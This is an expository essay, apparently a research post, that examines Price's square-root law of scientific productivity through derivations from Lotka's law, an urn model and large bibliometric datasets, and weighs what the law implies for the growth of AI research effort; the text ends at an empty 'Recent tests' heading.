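# Price's square-root law and the growth of AI's research talent

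## What did Price claim about the number of good scientists?

Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science, claimed that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the number of all scientists. This claim is less famous than Price's law, which he proposed in the 1960s. Under that law, half of the papers in a field come from its most prolific authors, a group about as large as the square root of the total number of authors. If the claim about good scientists holds for artificial intelligence (AI), where the number of researchers has multiplied since about 2012, then the supply of useful research effort has grown much more slowly than the number of researchers.

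### Price and his book

Price (1922–1983) came to the subject more or less by accident while teaching mathematics in Singapore in the late 1940s. He kept the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society in his bedroom while a new library was being built. According to Keats (2019), Price stacked the volumes by decade, starting from 1665, and saw that the height of the stacks rose exponentially. He presented the finding at a congress of historians of science in 1950. Later he led Yale's new Department of History of Science and Medicine. His former student Beaver recalled that Price helped bring national prominence to research about scientists while he was there.

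In *Little Science, Big Science*, a book of four lectures from Brookhaven National Laboratory, Price (1963) counted scientists, journals, papers and money to find the basic rules of how science grows. By most of these measures, science had doubled every ten to fifteen years since the seventeenth century. Growth like that cannot last. A review in The New York Review of Books repeated Price's illustration that, at the rate of the time, the United States would have two scientists for every man, woman and child within a century. Price expected growth to follow an S-curve and level off towards a ceiling, perhaps with some large swings on the way.

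Merton and Garfield, in their *Foreword* to the 1986 edition, called Price the father of scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. They also said he liked to speak of "laws" where other people would offer a hypothesis or an empirical generalization. A colleague, Henry Small, said Price took data seriously, but not too seriously.

### Who writes half of the papers

Price (1965) gave a clear early statement of his law in a conference paper, *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*. He wrote that half of the published literature typically comes from "about the square root of the total number of journals or of authors". If N is the number of people in the field and E is the size of the half-output group, the smallest group who together produce half of the output, then Price's law is E ≈ √N.

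Suppose 25 authors have written 100 papers. The square root of 25 is 5, so by Price's law a core of five authors wrote 50 papers, or ten each on average, and the other twenty wrote the remaining 50, or 2.5 each. The average core member is therefore four times as productive as the average outsider. This gap widens as the field grows, because the ratio is √N − 1 for a field of N authors. Among 10,000 authors, the core is 100 people, or 1% of the field instead of 20%, and its average member out-produces the average outsider by 99 to 1. Price was thus claiming that the core becomes a smaller fraction of the field as the field grows, and at a particular rate, which is a much stronger claim than the familiar observation that a few people do most of the work.

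Price gave the example of a country with a million publishing scientists, of whom 1,000 would account for half of the literature by volume and "probably" for 70 to 80 percent of its important content. The first figure follows directly from his square-root law. The second looks like a guess. Price reasoned that prolific authors also tend to write the more important papers, and that even a loose correlation would give the 1,000 a larger share of the important work. As evidence, he cited two unpublished papers then circulating at Yale, one on journals and one on the productivity of scientists.

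In 1976, Price gave the law a mathematical basis in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. He based it on Lotka's law, an older formula for how many authors write how many papers, and changed "about half" to "at least half". He called it "the so-called Price Law", and the name was still unsettled. A year earlier, in *Studies in Scientometrics I*, Price and Gürsey had used "Price's Law" for a different formula, which gives the number of authors with at least n papers. In what follows, Price's law always means the square-root rule for half of the output.

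### How fast good scientists multiply

Price's growth claim is that as a country trains more scientists, the number of good ones increases, in the words of The New York Review of Books, "only as the square root of the total number of scientists". Four times as many scientists would mean twice as many good ones, and a hundred times as many scientists would mean ten times as many good ones.

The reviewer also reported that science as a whole doubled every ten to fifteen years and very good science every twenty. These figures fit the square-root law only loosely. A quantity that grows as the square root of another takes twice as long to double, so very good science should double every twenty years if all science doubles every ten, but every thirty if all science doubles every fifteen.

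Price held that the cost of research rises as the square of the number of scientists, since a country that wants more of them has to attract them with higher salaries and better facilities. Under his square-root law, tripling the number of good scientists takes nine times as many scientists overall, which would cost eighty-one times as much. The United States was then spending about 2 percent of its gross national product on research and development, so the bill would come to 162 percent. The reviewer put it at "more than double our entire Gross National Product", which needs a starting share nearer 2.5 percent; the difference is presumably due to rounding.

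The meaning of the growth claim depends on how Price defined "good". The reviewer called his method of counting good scientists ingenious but did not describe it. If a good scientist is by definition a member of the half-output group, the growth claim only restates Price's law at every date. But "good" could also mean meeting a fixed standard, such as having written ten papers that other people rely on. Then the growth claim could be false even if Price's law is true, and checking it would require counts from at least two dates.

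Price's later papers do not quite repeat the growth claim, and it is hard to find a single settled view in them. In 1976 Price calculated that if you start with the million highest-ranked members of a population, the next million would add log 2 / log 1,000,000, or 5 percent. He had in mind library books, citations and the incomes of the rich, and the newcomers in this calculation are by construction the next best on a list that already exists. In 1965 he had suggested something harsher, that the stature of a field's core literature is measured by the logarithm of the number of authors, so that exponential growth in people would bring only linear growth in stature. Going from 10,000 authors to 1,000,000 multiplies the square root by ten but the logarithm by only one and a half.

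### Rousseau's law

The square root is older than Price, who did not mention the precedent. Social scientists had called it Rousseau's law, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, asked a mailing list of bibliometricians who had first credited Rousseau with it, and quoted several versions. One came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who wrote in 1978 that the volume of really "important" production is the square root of total production. Rescher's version concerns results where Price's concerns people: a million papers would contain a thousand important ones, whoever wrote them. (Rescher also has a wider theory of diminishing returns, in which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information.)

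It is doubtful whether Jean-Jacques Rousseau deserves the credit. The linguist George Zipf remarked in 1949 that the statement "seems to evade specific reference", although he thought its sense apparent in the *Social Contract*. In *Price and Rousseau* (2002), the mathematician Ronald Rousseau replied to Furner that the *Social Contract* makes the point explicitly, about the size of the elite who take part in government, but he quoted no passage.

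### Counting people and counting effort

Applying Price's claims to AI requires distinguishing between people, time and contribution. Head count, N, is the number of people doing research in a field, regardless of how much they produce. A researcher-year is one person doing research for one year. Quality-weighted effort, Q, is the sum over people, each weighted by how much they contribute.

In a hypothetical laboratory of five researchers, the best contributes 4 units of useful work in a full year, two others contribute 2 each, and the last two contribute 1 each. Head count is 5, the laboratory uses 5 researcher-years, and Q is 10. If one of the two weakest joins only in July, head count for the year is still 5, but researcher-years drop to 4.5 and Q to 9.5. The half-output group has two members, because the best researcher produces less than half the total and the best two together produce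 more than half. Two is about the square root of five, so this laboratory fits Price's law.

Suppose five more people join and all ten work a full year. Under *random entry*, newcomers are on average as able as the people already there, so Q doubles to 20 along with the head count. Under *ordered entry*, the most able people join first. If each of the five newcomers contributes 1 unit, Q rises only to 15. For Q to grow exactly as the square root of N, it would have to rise only to about 14.1, so the newcomers would average roughly 0.8 units each, compared with 2 for the first five.

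In the records Price used, counting people gives a different picture from counting researcher-years. Price and Gürsey followed a sample of 506 authors through seven annual indexes, from 1964 to 1970. Of these, 281 appeared in only one index, and 19 appeared in all seven. A head count over the whole period counts each of them once. Price and Gürsey found that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they keep publishing. Those who appeared for a single year put their names to about 1.1 papers in that year, while the persistent core put theirs to around four a year. Some of the inequality behind Price's law therefore arises because some people put in more years, and a count of researcher-years would already allow for that. How much is uncertain because, as Price and Gürsey noted, the training and research behind a single paper may take far longer than a year.

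### The argument about AI

The argument about AI begins in 2012, the year usually given for the start of the boom in deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks).

1. About √N of the N people in a research field produce half of its output.
2. The field's useful effort, Q, therefore grows only as √N.
3. AI's head count has grown exponentially since 2012.
4. So AI's useful effort has grown at half the rate of its head count.

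The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 by algebra. If N grows as e^(gt), then √N grows as e^(gt/2), so √N has half the growth rate and twice the doubling time. For example, if a hypothetical field doubled its head count every three years, after twelve years it would have sixteen times as many people and, on this argument, four times the useful effort. A forecaster who used the sixteenfold increase as the measure of useful effort in a model of AI progress would overstate the growth of that input by a factor of four.

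The premises can be tested with evidence. Ranked lists of authors can show whether √N people produce half of a field's output, and counts of authors and employees can show how fast AI's workforce grew. The "therefore" in premise 2 needs a different kind of test, because it goes from a fact about one moment to a conclusion about growth. That test is partly mathematical, but it also depends on who joined a field early, who joined late, and how good the latecomers were.

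## Where does the square root come from?

Price's derivation of the square root from Lotka's law works only if the number of authors falls at one particular rate as the number of papers per author rises, and the most productive author has written about as many papers as the field has authors. If either condition fails, the group that wrote half the papers can be many times larger than the square root of the number of authors.

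### Lotka's chemists and physicists

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, the American mathematician Alfred Lotka (1926) wanted to know how much "men of different calibre" contribute to the progress of science. He counted how many of the 6,891 names under A and B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts* had one entry, two entries and so on. He did the same for 1,325 names in Felix Auerbach's tables of the history of physics up to 1900. Auerbach listed only outstanding contributions, so this second count partly reflected quality. Lotka credited joint work only to the senior author.

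| Contributions | Chemists | Physicists | Inverse-square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

In both lists, about a quarter as many people had two contributions as had one. Lotka put the ratio for three contributions at about a ninth, although it was nearer an eighth for the chemists and a sixth for the physicists. Lotka's law generalizes the pattern: the number of authors with x papers is proportional to 1/x^α. Lotka fitted α = 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists, and rounded the exponent to 2 for his "inverse square law".

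Lotka fitted these exponents without the most prolific authors. He left out chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17 because he thought there were too few of them for the counts to be reliable. In *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, Bensman and Smolinsky (2016) calculated that this removed 17 percent of the chemists' papers and 13 percent of the physicists'. The omission may not have mattered much for Lotka's purposes, but it matters for Price's law, which is about the most prolific authors. Bensman and Smolinsky also pointed out that statisticians now consider Lotka's method, fitting a straight line to a graph with logarithmic axes, unreliable.

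### Half-way on a logarithmic scale

The derivation is easiest if we treat papers as a continuous quantity, so that an author can have 1.4 of them. In a field of N authors, each with at least one paper, the number with exactly x papers falls as 1/x² if α = 2. The number with at least x papers then falls as 1/x, and since it is N at x = 1, it equals N/x. It reaches one at x = N, so we assume that the most productive author has N papers.

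1. Between x papers and a slightly higher level x + dx there are (N/x²)dx authors. Each has about x papers, so together they wrote (N/x)dx.
2. Adding this up from x = 1 to x = N gives the field's total output, N ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Adding it up only from some level x to N gives the output of everybody above that level, N ln N − N ln x.
4. This is half of the total when ln x = ½ ln N, which means x = √N.
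5. The number of authors with at least √N papers is N/√N, which is √N.

A field of 10,000 authors produces about 92,000 papers, or a little over nine each. Half of those papers come from authors who wrote more than 100 each, and there are about 100 such authors.

The square root is easier to explain if you group authors by doublings of their paper count. Of the 10,000 authors, 5,000 have between one and two papers, 2,500 have between two and four, and 1,250 have between four and eight. Each band has half as many people as the one below, but each person writes twice as much on average, so every band produces about 6,900 papers. It takes a little over thirteen doublings to get from 1 to 10,000, and half of the output comes from authors above the midpoint of that range. On a logarithmic scale from 1 to N, the midpoint is √N. With any other exponent, the bands would not produce equal totals.

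Real authors write whole papers, which shifts the result slightly. The whole-number counterpart of the derivation is Zipf's law, under which the second most productive author has half as many papers as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. In a field of 10,000 authors, the top 100 then write 53 percent of the papers, and the top 75 write half. Price's later wording, "at least half", fits this version better than "about half".

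In the general form of Price's law, the top N^θ authors produce a fraction θ of the output. *A characterization of distributions which satisfy Price's Law* (Egghe and Rousseau, 1986) proves that this holds exactly only if the combined output of the top r authors is proportional to log r. Taken literally, this gives the most productive author no papers, because log 1 is zero. Zipf's law approaches the required form in large fields but never reaches it.

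### How many papers does the top author have?

The assumption that the top author in a field of N people has N papers seems reasonable when N is 25, but when N is 10,000 it requires someone to have written 10,000 papers.

Suppose instead that the top author has M papers, with the same exponent and number of authors. The total becomes N ln M, the half-way level becomes √M, and the number of people above that level is N/√M − N/M. If M is √N, which is 100 papers in a field of 10,000 people, the half-way level drops to ten papers. The half-output group is then 900 people, close to N^(3/4), which is 1,000. Counting in whole papers reduces the group to about 750, which is still more than seven times the 100 that Price's law gives.

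This difficulty was known early on, and Price helped to work it out. Egghe (2005), in *Zipfian and Lotkaian continuous concentration theory*, showed that with α = 2, Price's law requires the top author's output to equal the constant in Lotka's law, which is about N in the continuous version. Egghe writes that Paul Allison, Price and three colleagues had already found this condition in 1976, through a long approximate calculation in *Lotka's Law: A Problem in Its Interpretation and Application*. That paper apparently grew out of "lengthy and frequently heated correspondence" among the five about whether the square-root law was valid. Rousseau later cited it as having shown that Price's law is "too simple".

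Egghe and Rousseau followed similar reasoning and let the constant in Lotka's law lie anywhere between the top author's output and the square of that output. At one end, the group that produces half the output has √N members, and at the other it has N^(3/4). They got the same results as Egghe (1987), in *An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka*, with a shorter derivation.

We can use Lotka's own table to judge which end is more realistic. His most productive chemist, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, and the next had 114. There were 6,891 chemists, so N is far above both figures, and √N is 83. The inverse-square law predicts about 42 chemists with more than 100 papers, but the table has only four, although Lotka remarked in a footnote that there were somewhat more very productive people than his law predicts. Bensman (2016), in *Lotka's Law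 Reverse-Engineered*, argued that the law needs an exponential cut-off, meaning that beyond some level the number of authors falls much faster than 1/x².

In the same table, the most prolific 604 or so chemists wrote half of the chemistry papers, whereas Price's law predicts 83. For physicists the number is about 179, and the law predicts 36. Both observed numbers are much closer to N^(3/4) than to √N, so the data behind the inverse-square law do not fit the square-root law that Price derived from it.

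### Steeper distributions

If α is above 2, the half-output group is no longer a power of N. It becomes a fixed fraction of the field.

The number of authors with at least x papers is N/x^a, where a = α − 1 is the tail index. When a is above 1, very prolific authors are so rare that the average number of papers per author is finite, at a/(a − 1), even with no limit on how much one person can write. Authors above level x produce a fraction 1/x^(a−1) of all papers. For α = 3 this fraction is 1/x, so the half-way level is two papers, and a quarter of all authors are above it. For α = 2.5 the half-way level is four papers, and an eighth of all authors are above it. Neither the half-way level nor the share of authors above it depends on N, so a field of a million authors has a hundred times as many people above that level as a field of ten thousand.

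In general, the most prolific authors who together write half the papers make up a fraction 0.5^((α−1)/(α−2)) of the field. This follows from Egghe's formula for the share of papers written by any top fraction of authors. The exponent (α−1)/(α−2) is the average number of papers per author, so the group is an eighth of the field (0.5³) when the average is three papers and a quarter (0.5²) when the average is two.

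| Authors in the field | Price's law | α = 2, top author has √N papers | α = 2.5 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 30,600 | 125,000 | 250,000 |

In a field of 100 authors, Price's law implies that 10 people write half the papers, and an exponent of 2.5 implies 13. With a million authors, the two results differ by a factor of 125. Small fields are therefore a poor place to test the law, and a few that seem to fit it are weak evidence about large ones.

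The last two columns assume no ceiling on individual output, an assumption that matters most when N is small. If the top author's output stops at the level that only one person is expected to reach, the group at α = 2.5 is about 21 people out of 100 and 1,430 out of 10,000. With a million authors, the ceiling adds only 3 percent to the group's size.

With α below 2, each doubling band instead produces more than the one below it, so output is concentrated at the very top, and the half-output group approaches a fixed number of people however large the field becomes. At α = 1.8 that number is 15, though this case should not be taken too literally, because the top author would need far more than N papers. The square root appears only at α = 2, the boundary between exponents that give a fixed number of people and those that give a fixed fraction of the field. Lotka's two estimates, 1.888 and 2.021,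 fall on opposite sides of that boundary.

### Merging ten fields

Even if every field obeyed Price's law, a combination of fields might not. The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) explains why, using ten identical research communities as an example. In physics, an intensive quantity is one like pressure, which stays the same when you connect ten identical vessels of gas. The share of authors who produce half of the papers should also stay the same when you combine ten identical communities.

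Suppose ten fields have 10,000 authors each, no author works in two of them, and 100 people in each field write half of its papers, as Price's law predicts. If the fields are merged into one field of 100,000 authors, those 1,000 people still write half of the papers. Under Price's law, however, half should come from only √100,000, or about 316, people. If each field has the distribution from the derivation above, the top 316 write only 38 percent.

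This is the problem of the top author again. Merging the fields multiplies the number of authors by ten but does not give any author more papers. The merged field would need somebody with about 100,000 papers, but its most productive member still has 10,000.

Because real fields are not identical, a merged field could in theory still satisfy the law, but this would require authors with 100,000 papers, and there are none. If output followed the inverse-square law with no upper limit, one field in ten would typically have an author who had written about ten times as much as the top author elsewhere, and including that author could make the merged field satisfy the law.

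Since the law cannot hold both for the parts and for the whole, its prediction depends on how one defines the field. Computer vision and language processing, for example, could count as two fields or as parts of a single field called machine learning. If they have equally many authors and no authors in common, counting them as two fields makes the predicted core about 40 percent larger in total. This freedom also makes it easy to find a field size at which the law looks right. Under the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the people produce four fifths of the output, 0.7 percent of the people produce half, according to the same blog post. Price's law gives the same figure for a field of about 23,000 people.

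The choice of time period also affects the exponent. *The Dependence of Lotka's Law on the Selection of Time Periods* covers mathematical logic from 1874 to 1990. When the chosen period catches only part of many authors' careers, the distribution becomes steeper, with a higher α and less concentration at the top. Rapid growth can strengthen this effect. Among authors with equally long careers, the Lotka pattern disappears completely. A short window on a fast-growing field could therefore give a different exponent from a long one, even if no individual's rate of work had changed.

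### A distribution made to fit

Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, put the square-root law into exact probabilistic terms, defined a probability distribution that satisfies it, and proposed calling it the Price distribution. They also worked out how it relates to the laws of Lotka and Zipf. Their work shows that the law is mathematically coherent, but they looked for evidence that the distribution describes how much real authors publish and found none.

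### Success breeds success

In 1976, Price proposed that these distributions arise from cumulative advantage, in which each success makes the next one more likely.

His simplest version gives every author an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red counts as a success, such as publishing a paper. The author then puts the ball back, adds another red one and draws again. Drawing black ends the game. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 on the first draw, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. Half of the authors get at least one success, a third get at least two and a quarter get at least three. Of N authors, N/(n + 1) get at least n successes, which for large n is the same 1/x pattern as before.

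In this model, the top author's N papers follow from the urn game, in which one urn out of N ends with at least N − 1 successes. The total number of successes is close to N ln N, which gives the square-root law. With 10,000 urns, the 100 most successful collect about 59 percent of all successes.

Price contrasted this with the mathematician George Pólya's older urn scheme, in which a failure also adds a black ball and makes further failure more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton had named this two-sided process the Matthew effect, after the Bible verse in which those who have are given more, and those who have not lose even what they have. Price kept only the part in which success makes further success more likely. He reasoned that nobody records a failure to publish, so it should not count against an author.

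He then generalized the model with a single parameter, m, which makes the exponent for large x equal to m + 2. The urn game is the limiting case m = 0. For real authors, however, Price concluded that m was around 1, or perhaps 0.7, which puts α between 2.7 and 3. One of his reasons was the number of papers the most productive authors write. With m = 0, the most productive of a million authors would have a million papers. With m = 1 they would have about 1,000, and with m = 0.7 about 3,400, not far from the 3,904 papers attributed to the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell, which Price gave as the world record.

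Price argued that Lotka could have found an exponent of 2 even if the true one was closer to 3, because the two are hard to tell apart among authors with few papers. With m = 1, exactly four times as many authors have one paper as have two, the same ratio as under the inverse-square law. Ten times as many have one as have three, compared with nine times under that law. The difference becomes clear among prolific authors, whom Lotka had mostly left out of his fit.

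Price's law fails by a wide margin in his own model. Counting whole papers, the most productive authors who together write half the papers make up a sixth of all authors at m = 1 and about 12 percent at m = 0.7. For a million authors, that is between 120,000 and 170,000 people, while the square root gives 1,000. Price did not draw this conclusion. He attributed the failures of the empirical laws to m being "small but non-zero", which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 0.7 or 1. He did allow that the limiting case might hold for a complete bibliography over all time if scientists did not have finite careers.

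All of the urns in the urn game are identical at the start, so the players who end up with half of the successes were no better than the others. They were lucky early, and the rules magnified their luck. Real scientists do differ in ability, and the model's realistic-looking distribution is not much evidence that careers work this way. Lotka had warned in 1926 that one can learn almost nothing about the causes of such a curve from its shape. But his warning applies equally to inferring ability from the curve. To get from a small group of prolific authors to a small group of good scientists, Price also had to assume that the prolific authors are prolific because they are good.

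## Do the top √N authors produce half of the work?

In almost every large data set, the √N most prolific authors wrote far less than half of the papers, and it often took around 15 percent of all authors to reach half. Price's law therefore overstates how concentrated publishing is, though popular accounts sometimes claim that an even smaller group than √N writes half. Citations are more concentrated than papers, but in most fields the top √N authors still receive less than half of them.

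### Fifty data sets

Few people tested the law in its first twenty years. Nicholls (1988), in *Price's square root law*, collected 50 data sets and calculated the share of papers written by the top √N authors. The share was well below half, and reaching half took many more than √N authors. In some data sets, people with a single paper together wrote more than half of the papers, so even all the authors with two or more papers combined wrote less than half. Nicholls saw little reason to expect further tests to support the law.

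Glänzel and Schubert ran one of the few earlier tests, using Lotka's data on chemists. According to Nicholls, they found that the top √N chemists had written less than 20 percent of the papers. They also mentioned several dozen other data sets, without details, and concluded that "even the most productive authors are not productive enough", which is again the problem of the top author.

Lotka's law did better than Price's law in these tests, provided that the exponent could differ from 2. Nicholls found that α ≈ 2.5 fits the sciences and humanities well and α ≈ 3 the social sciences. Counting whole papers, and with no ceiling on individual output, those exponents imply that about 14 percent and 32 percent of all authors, respectively, write half of the papers. (Both are a little higher than the eighth and the quarter that the continuous version gives.)

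*Patterns of Productivity in the Finance Literature* (Chung and Cox, 1990) reports exponents between 1.95 and 3.26 for single finance journals and almost exactly 2 for a large collection of them. Price's law still fit poorly, because it requires both an exponent of 2 and that impossibly productive top author. For economics, *Patterns of Research Output and Author Concentration in the Economics Literature* (Cox and Chung, 1991) reports exponents between 2.04 and 3.11 for single journals and 1.84 for a large collection.

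I would not rely too heavily on the exact exponents. Nicholls (1989) complained in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law* that most tests of Lotka's law are not comparable, because researchers counted papers and fitted curves in different ways. A direct test of Price's law avoids some of this problem because you rank the authors and add up their papers without fitting a curve.

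### Millions of authors

Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, used 7.7 million journal articles from 2003 to 2011 and sorted their authors into 30 broad fields. Someone who published in several fields counts once in each, which brings the total to 17.2 million authors. On average across fields, 14.5 percent of the authors wrote half of the papers. The smallest field has 43,614 authors, so √N is less than half a percent of the authors in every field. √N would equal 14.5 percent of the authors only in a field of about 48 people.

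Their data also allow a rough check of Price's claim that the core becomes a smaller fraction of a field as the field grows. Clinical medicine has about 75 times as many authors as information and communication sciences, the smallest field, so by Price's law its core should be 8.6 times smaller as a fraction of the field. In the smallest field, a little over a fifth of the authors wrote half of the papers. In clinical medicine, between 4.5 and 16 percent did, a fraction one and a half to five times smaller. Differences between disciplines probably matter more than size here, since astronomy has only a twenty-fifth as many authors as clinical medicine but is more concentrated.

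Survey results are similar. Kwiek (2015), in *The European research elite*, asked academics in 11 European countries how many articles they had published in the previous three years. Among the 13,908 who did research, the top 10 percent or so wrote 45.9 percent of the articles, and the top 5 percent wrote 33 percent. That 5 percent is about 695 people, about six times the 118 who would write half of the articles under Price's law.

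The share of the top tenth varied a lot between countries, from 33 percent in Italy to 73 percent in Austria. Most of the difference came from everybody else. Top performers reported about 27 articles each in Italy and 23 in Austria, while the rest averaged nearly seven in Italy and only one in Austria. High concentration can therefore mean that the ordinary academic publishes little, and need not mean that the stars are unusually good. (All of these numbers are self-reported, and response rates were 10 percent or lower in some countries, including Austria.)

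Kwiek has since moved from surveys to publication records. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021. They cite their earlier finding that the top 1 percent of Polish scientists produced about 10 percent of the national output and the top 10 percent produced about half, with little change over three decades. The top 10 percent of a population that size is about 14,400 people, while √N is about 380.

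The most striking figures in support of Price's law come from *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014). Of 15.2 million authors in the Scopus database, 150,608, or 1 percent, published every year from 1996 to 2011. Of all papers, 41.7 percent had at least one of these people as an author.

This sounds nearly like half of the output from a tiny group, but the group is 39 times larger than √N, which is 3,893. The 41.7 percent also gives the core the whole of any paper that a core member had a part in. We can correct for this with the averages that Ioannidis and colleagues report, about 123 papers for a core member and 4.9 for anyone else. If every author of a paper gets one credit, the core held about 20 percent of the credits. (The most prolific 1 percent would have somewhat more, since the core consists of people who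 never skipped a year and leaves out some who published more.)

| Population | Authors | √N | Group measured | Group's share of papers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European academics | 13,908 | 118 | 695 | 33% | Kwiek |
| Polish scientists | 144,314 | 380 | 14,400 | about 50% | Kwiek and Roszka |
| Astronomy | 129,000 | 359 | 6,600 | 52% | Ruiz-Castillo and Costas |
| Computer science | 416,000 | 645 | 22,900 | 34% | Ruiz-Castillo and Costas |
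| Clinical medicine | 3,250,000 | 1,803 | 146,000 | 42% | Ruiz-Castillo and Costas |
| All fields | 15,153,100 | 3,893 | 150,608 | 20% | Ioannidis and colleagues |

None of these studies was designed to test the square-root law, so they all measured groups much larger than √N. In this literature, *top performers* usually means the best 10 or 20 percent, as *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024) explains. But a group cannot write more papers than a larger group that contains it, so if 22,900 computer scientists wrote a third of the papers, the top 645 of them wrote less than a third.

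### Can citations rescue the law?

Price thought that important work was more concentrated than papers in general, and he was right if citations are the measure. In finance, the law comes fairly close to holding for citations. Chung, Cox and Mitchell (2001), in *Citation patterns in the finance literature*, counted everybody whose work the leading finance journals had cited over 25 years. Of these 12,637 people, the top 1 percent, or 126 people, received more than a third of the citations, and √N is 112. Including people whom these journals never cited would raise √N and bring the top √N's share a little closer to half.

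The law fits science as a whole much less well. Ioannidis and colleagues report that authors in the continuously publishing core averaged 2,550 citations, while other authors averaged 58. If each author gets full credit for a paper's citations, the core therefore had about 31 percent of them. This is more than its 20 percent of papers but still less than half, even though the core has 39 times √N authors.

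Core members were also authors on 87.1 percent of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations. Again, a paper counts if it has at least one core member among its authors, so papers with more authors are more likely to count. Senior scientists who run a laboratory often put their names on most of its papers, which helps them to publish every year. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that many of the people outside the core are trainees or support staff. The 87.1 percent may therefore partly reflect who runs the laboratories, and it does not measure how much of the work the core did.

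The best case for the law comes from Quebec. In *Which Scientific Elite?*, Larivière, Macaluso and colleagues (2009) looked up what 13,479 professors and university researchers had published from 2000 to 2007. Of the 745 in education, 3 to 4 percent received 80 percent of the citations. The square root of 745 is about 27, or 3.7 percent of the group, so the law holds there by a wide margin. The same is roughly true of the humanities and of professions such as law and social work. In the natural sciences and engineering, 15 to 20 percent of researchers received 80 percent of the citations.

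I don't think the result for education is good evidence about the field. The database covered journals, mostly in English, while many of these researchers wrote books or published in French. At most a fifth of them had any citations in it. If a database misses most of a field's work, the few people it covers will seem to dominate the field.

Prolific authors are also not necessarily the good ones. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found that the number of papers a person writes has a correlation of only 0.02 with average citations per paper, but 0.67 with total citations. Prolific authors collect more citations because they write more papers, and their typical paper is cited no more than anyone else's. In Quebec, about two thirds of the top tenth by number of papers were also in the top tenth by citations.

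For quality-weighted effort, the total matters more, since ten useful papers are worth more than one. But citations measure quality only loosely, because they also depend on the journal's prestige and, through the Matthew effect, the author's reputation. This probably makes quality look more concentrated than it is. Kwiek and Roszka found that papers in the top tenth of journals come overwhelmingly from the most productive tenth of scientists, but part of this result follows from their method, which weighted papers by journal prestige when measuring productivity.

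Useful work could instead be far more concentrated than citations are, if one breakthrough is worth thousands of ordinary papers. Measuring value by citations means treating a paper with 1,000 citations as worth a hundred papers with ten each, and I know of no good way to check whether it is. The evidence against the square-root law is therefore strong for papers, fairly strong for citations and rather weak for the value of research.

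### Who counts as an author, and for how much

The size of the half-output group also depends on choices that have little to do with how good anybody is.

In the data of Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, about 69 percent of authors had just one paper in nine years. Many are students who left research, or doctors who helped with one trial. Some are not separate people, because the study's software sometimes splits one person's papers between several records. The law also fails when the least prolific authors are excluded. In computer science, 75,717 people wrote more papers than the field's average. The law predicts that the top 275 of them, the square root of that number, wrote half of the group's papers, but even the top 7,200 wrote only 32 percent.

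Counting people with no papers makes output look more concentrated. In Quebec, 9.2 percent of all education researchers wrote 80 percent of the indexed papers, but among those with at least one paper, it took 54 percent to produce the same share. Excluding people with no papers moved education from the most concentrated field to the least. Price's N is the number of authors, so the 54 percent figure is the relevant one for his law. A company's head count is more like the count of all researchers, since it includes people who never publish.

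A short time window makes someone who publishes every few years look like a one-paper author. Even over the sixteen years that Ioannidis and colleagues studied, 58 percent of author records had papers in only one calendar year. Output is less concentrated among people with stable careers. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas cite a survey of 1,569 tenured academics in Norway, in which 18 percent wrote half of the publications. That is about 280 people, while the square root of 1,569 is about 40.

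**Field borders.** Single journals in finance and economics have higher exponents than large collections of journals, probably because a prolific economist spreads papers over many journals and each contains only a few of them. Including more journals brings these papers together, which makes output more concentrated. It also adds authors, which reduces the fraction of authors in the core under Price's law. When the added journals have entirely different authors, only this second effect remains, as in the example of the ten merged fields.

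All the paper counts so far credit each coauthor with a whole paper. Under fractional counting, ten coauthors get a tenth of a paper each. The choice greatly affects who ranks at the top. *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (Martin, Ball and colleagues, 2013) studied about 460,000 papers from the *Physical Review* journals. Removing the 0.7 percent of papers with fifty or more authors left only one of the 50 most prolific physicists on the list. The other 49 owed their rank to huge collaborations, mostly in particle physics.

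The choice affects the overall inequality much less. With credit divided among coauthors, Martin and colleagues found that 20 percent of the physicists produced about 80 percent of the output. If we generously assume that the same split held again within the top fifth, within the top fifth of that group, and so on, half of the output would come from 0.7 percent of the authors. That is about 1,650 people, whereas Price's law predicts √N, or 485.

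Fractional counting increased concentration in the 30 fields of Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, even though it takes credit away from members of large teams. Authors with below-average output had 40 percent of the credit under whole counting and 30 percent under fractional counting. A great many people have only one paper with many coauthors, and someone who shares that paper with nine others drops from one paper to a tenth of a paper. In computer science, the most productive 5.7 percent had 40 percent of the divided credit. That is still about 23,700 people, whereas Price's law predicts that 645 people would have half.

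### Recent tests

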